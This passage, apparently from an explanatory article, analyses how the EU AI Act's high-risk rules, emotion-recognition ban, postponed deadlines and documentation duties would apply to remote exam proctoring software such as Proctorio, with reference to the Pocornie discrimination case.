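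The Act's high-risk rules exempt some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks without posing a significant risk. Vendors might argue that their software qualifies because it only flags events and leaves decisions to people. This argument looks weak for proctoring, since detecting prohibited behaviour is on the list of high-risk uses. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a suspicion score based on a student's behaviour probably counts as profiling.

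The Act's separate list of high-risk biometric systems excludes verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A vendor could therefore argue that an identity check like ExamID's, sold separately from monitoring, is not high-risk, even though it can wrongly reject genuine students.

The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in education from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, would cover software that treats a nervous expression as a sign of cheating. It doesn't cover software that only detects a face or where a student is looking, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines specifically say that eye tracking in online exams is allowed if the software doesn't infer emotions. The ban therefore doesn't address the main causes of racial disparities in proctoring.

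The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for exam monitoring. Products already on sale by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Students taking remote exams in Europe can't rely on these protections yet, but data protection and equal treatment laws already apply.

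### Would the Act have opened the vendors' audits?

The Act would have forced vendors to disclose some of what they kept private, but probably not the audit reports, which Proctorio offers to current and prospective partners. The Act requires vendors to keep technical documentation, including signed test reports, and to give it to regulators on request. Students and broadcasters such as RTL Nieuws would have no right to see it.

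The instructions for use are more promising because they must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups of people. Vendors must also submit the instructions to a public EU database. Anyone could then look up the error rates by skin tone that Proctorio has not published, provided regulators decide that this breakdown is appropriate for a face detector. The public might see only the average if vendors can decide for themselves that it isn't.

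The Act lets vendors of exam-monitoring software assess their own compliance, so it would not have required an outside audit like BABL AI's. A regulator can check a vendor's assessment later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The new powers could have mattered most in Pocornie's case, in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could not check Proctorio's secret investigation. The Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law demand a vendor's documentation, if their government has designated them to do so. With that power, the Institute could have examined the test reports behind the vendor's assurances, though confidentiality rules might still have kept Pocornie from reading them.
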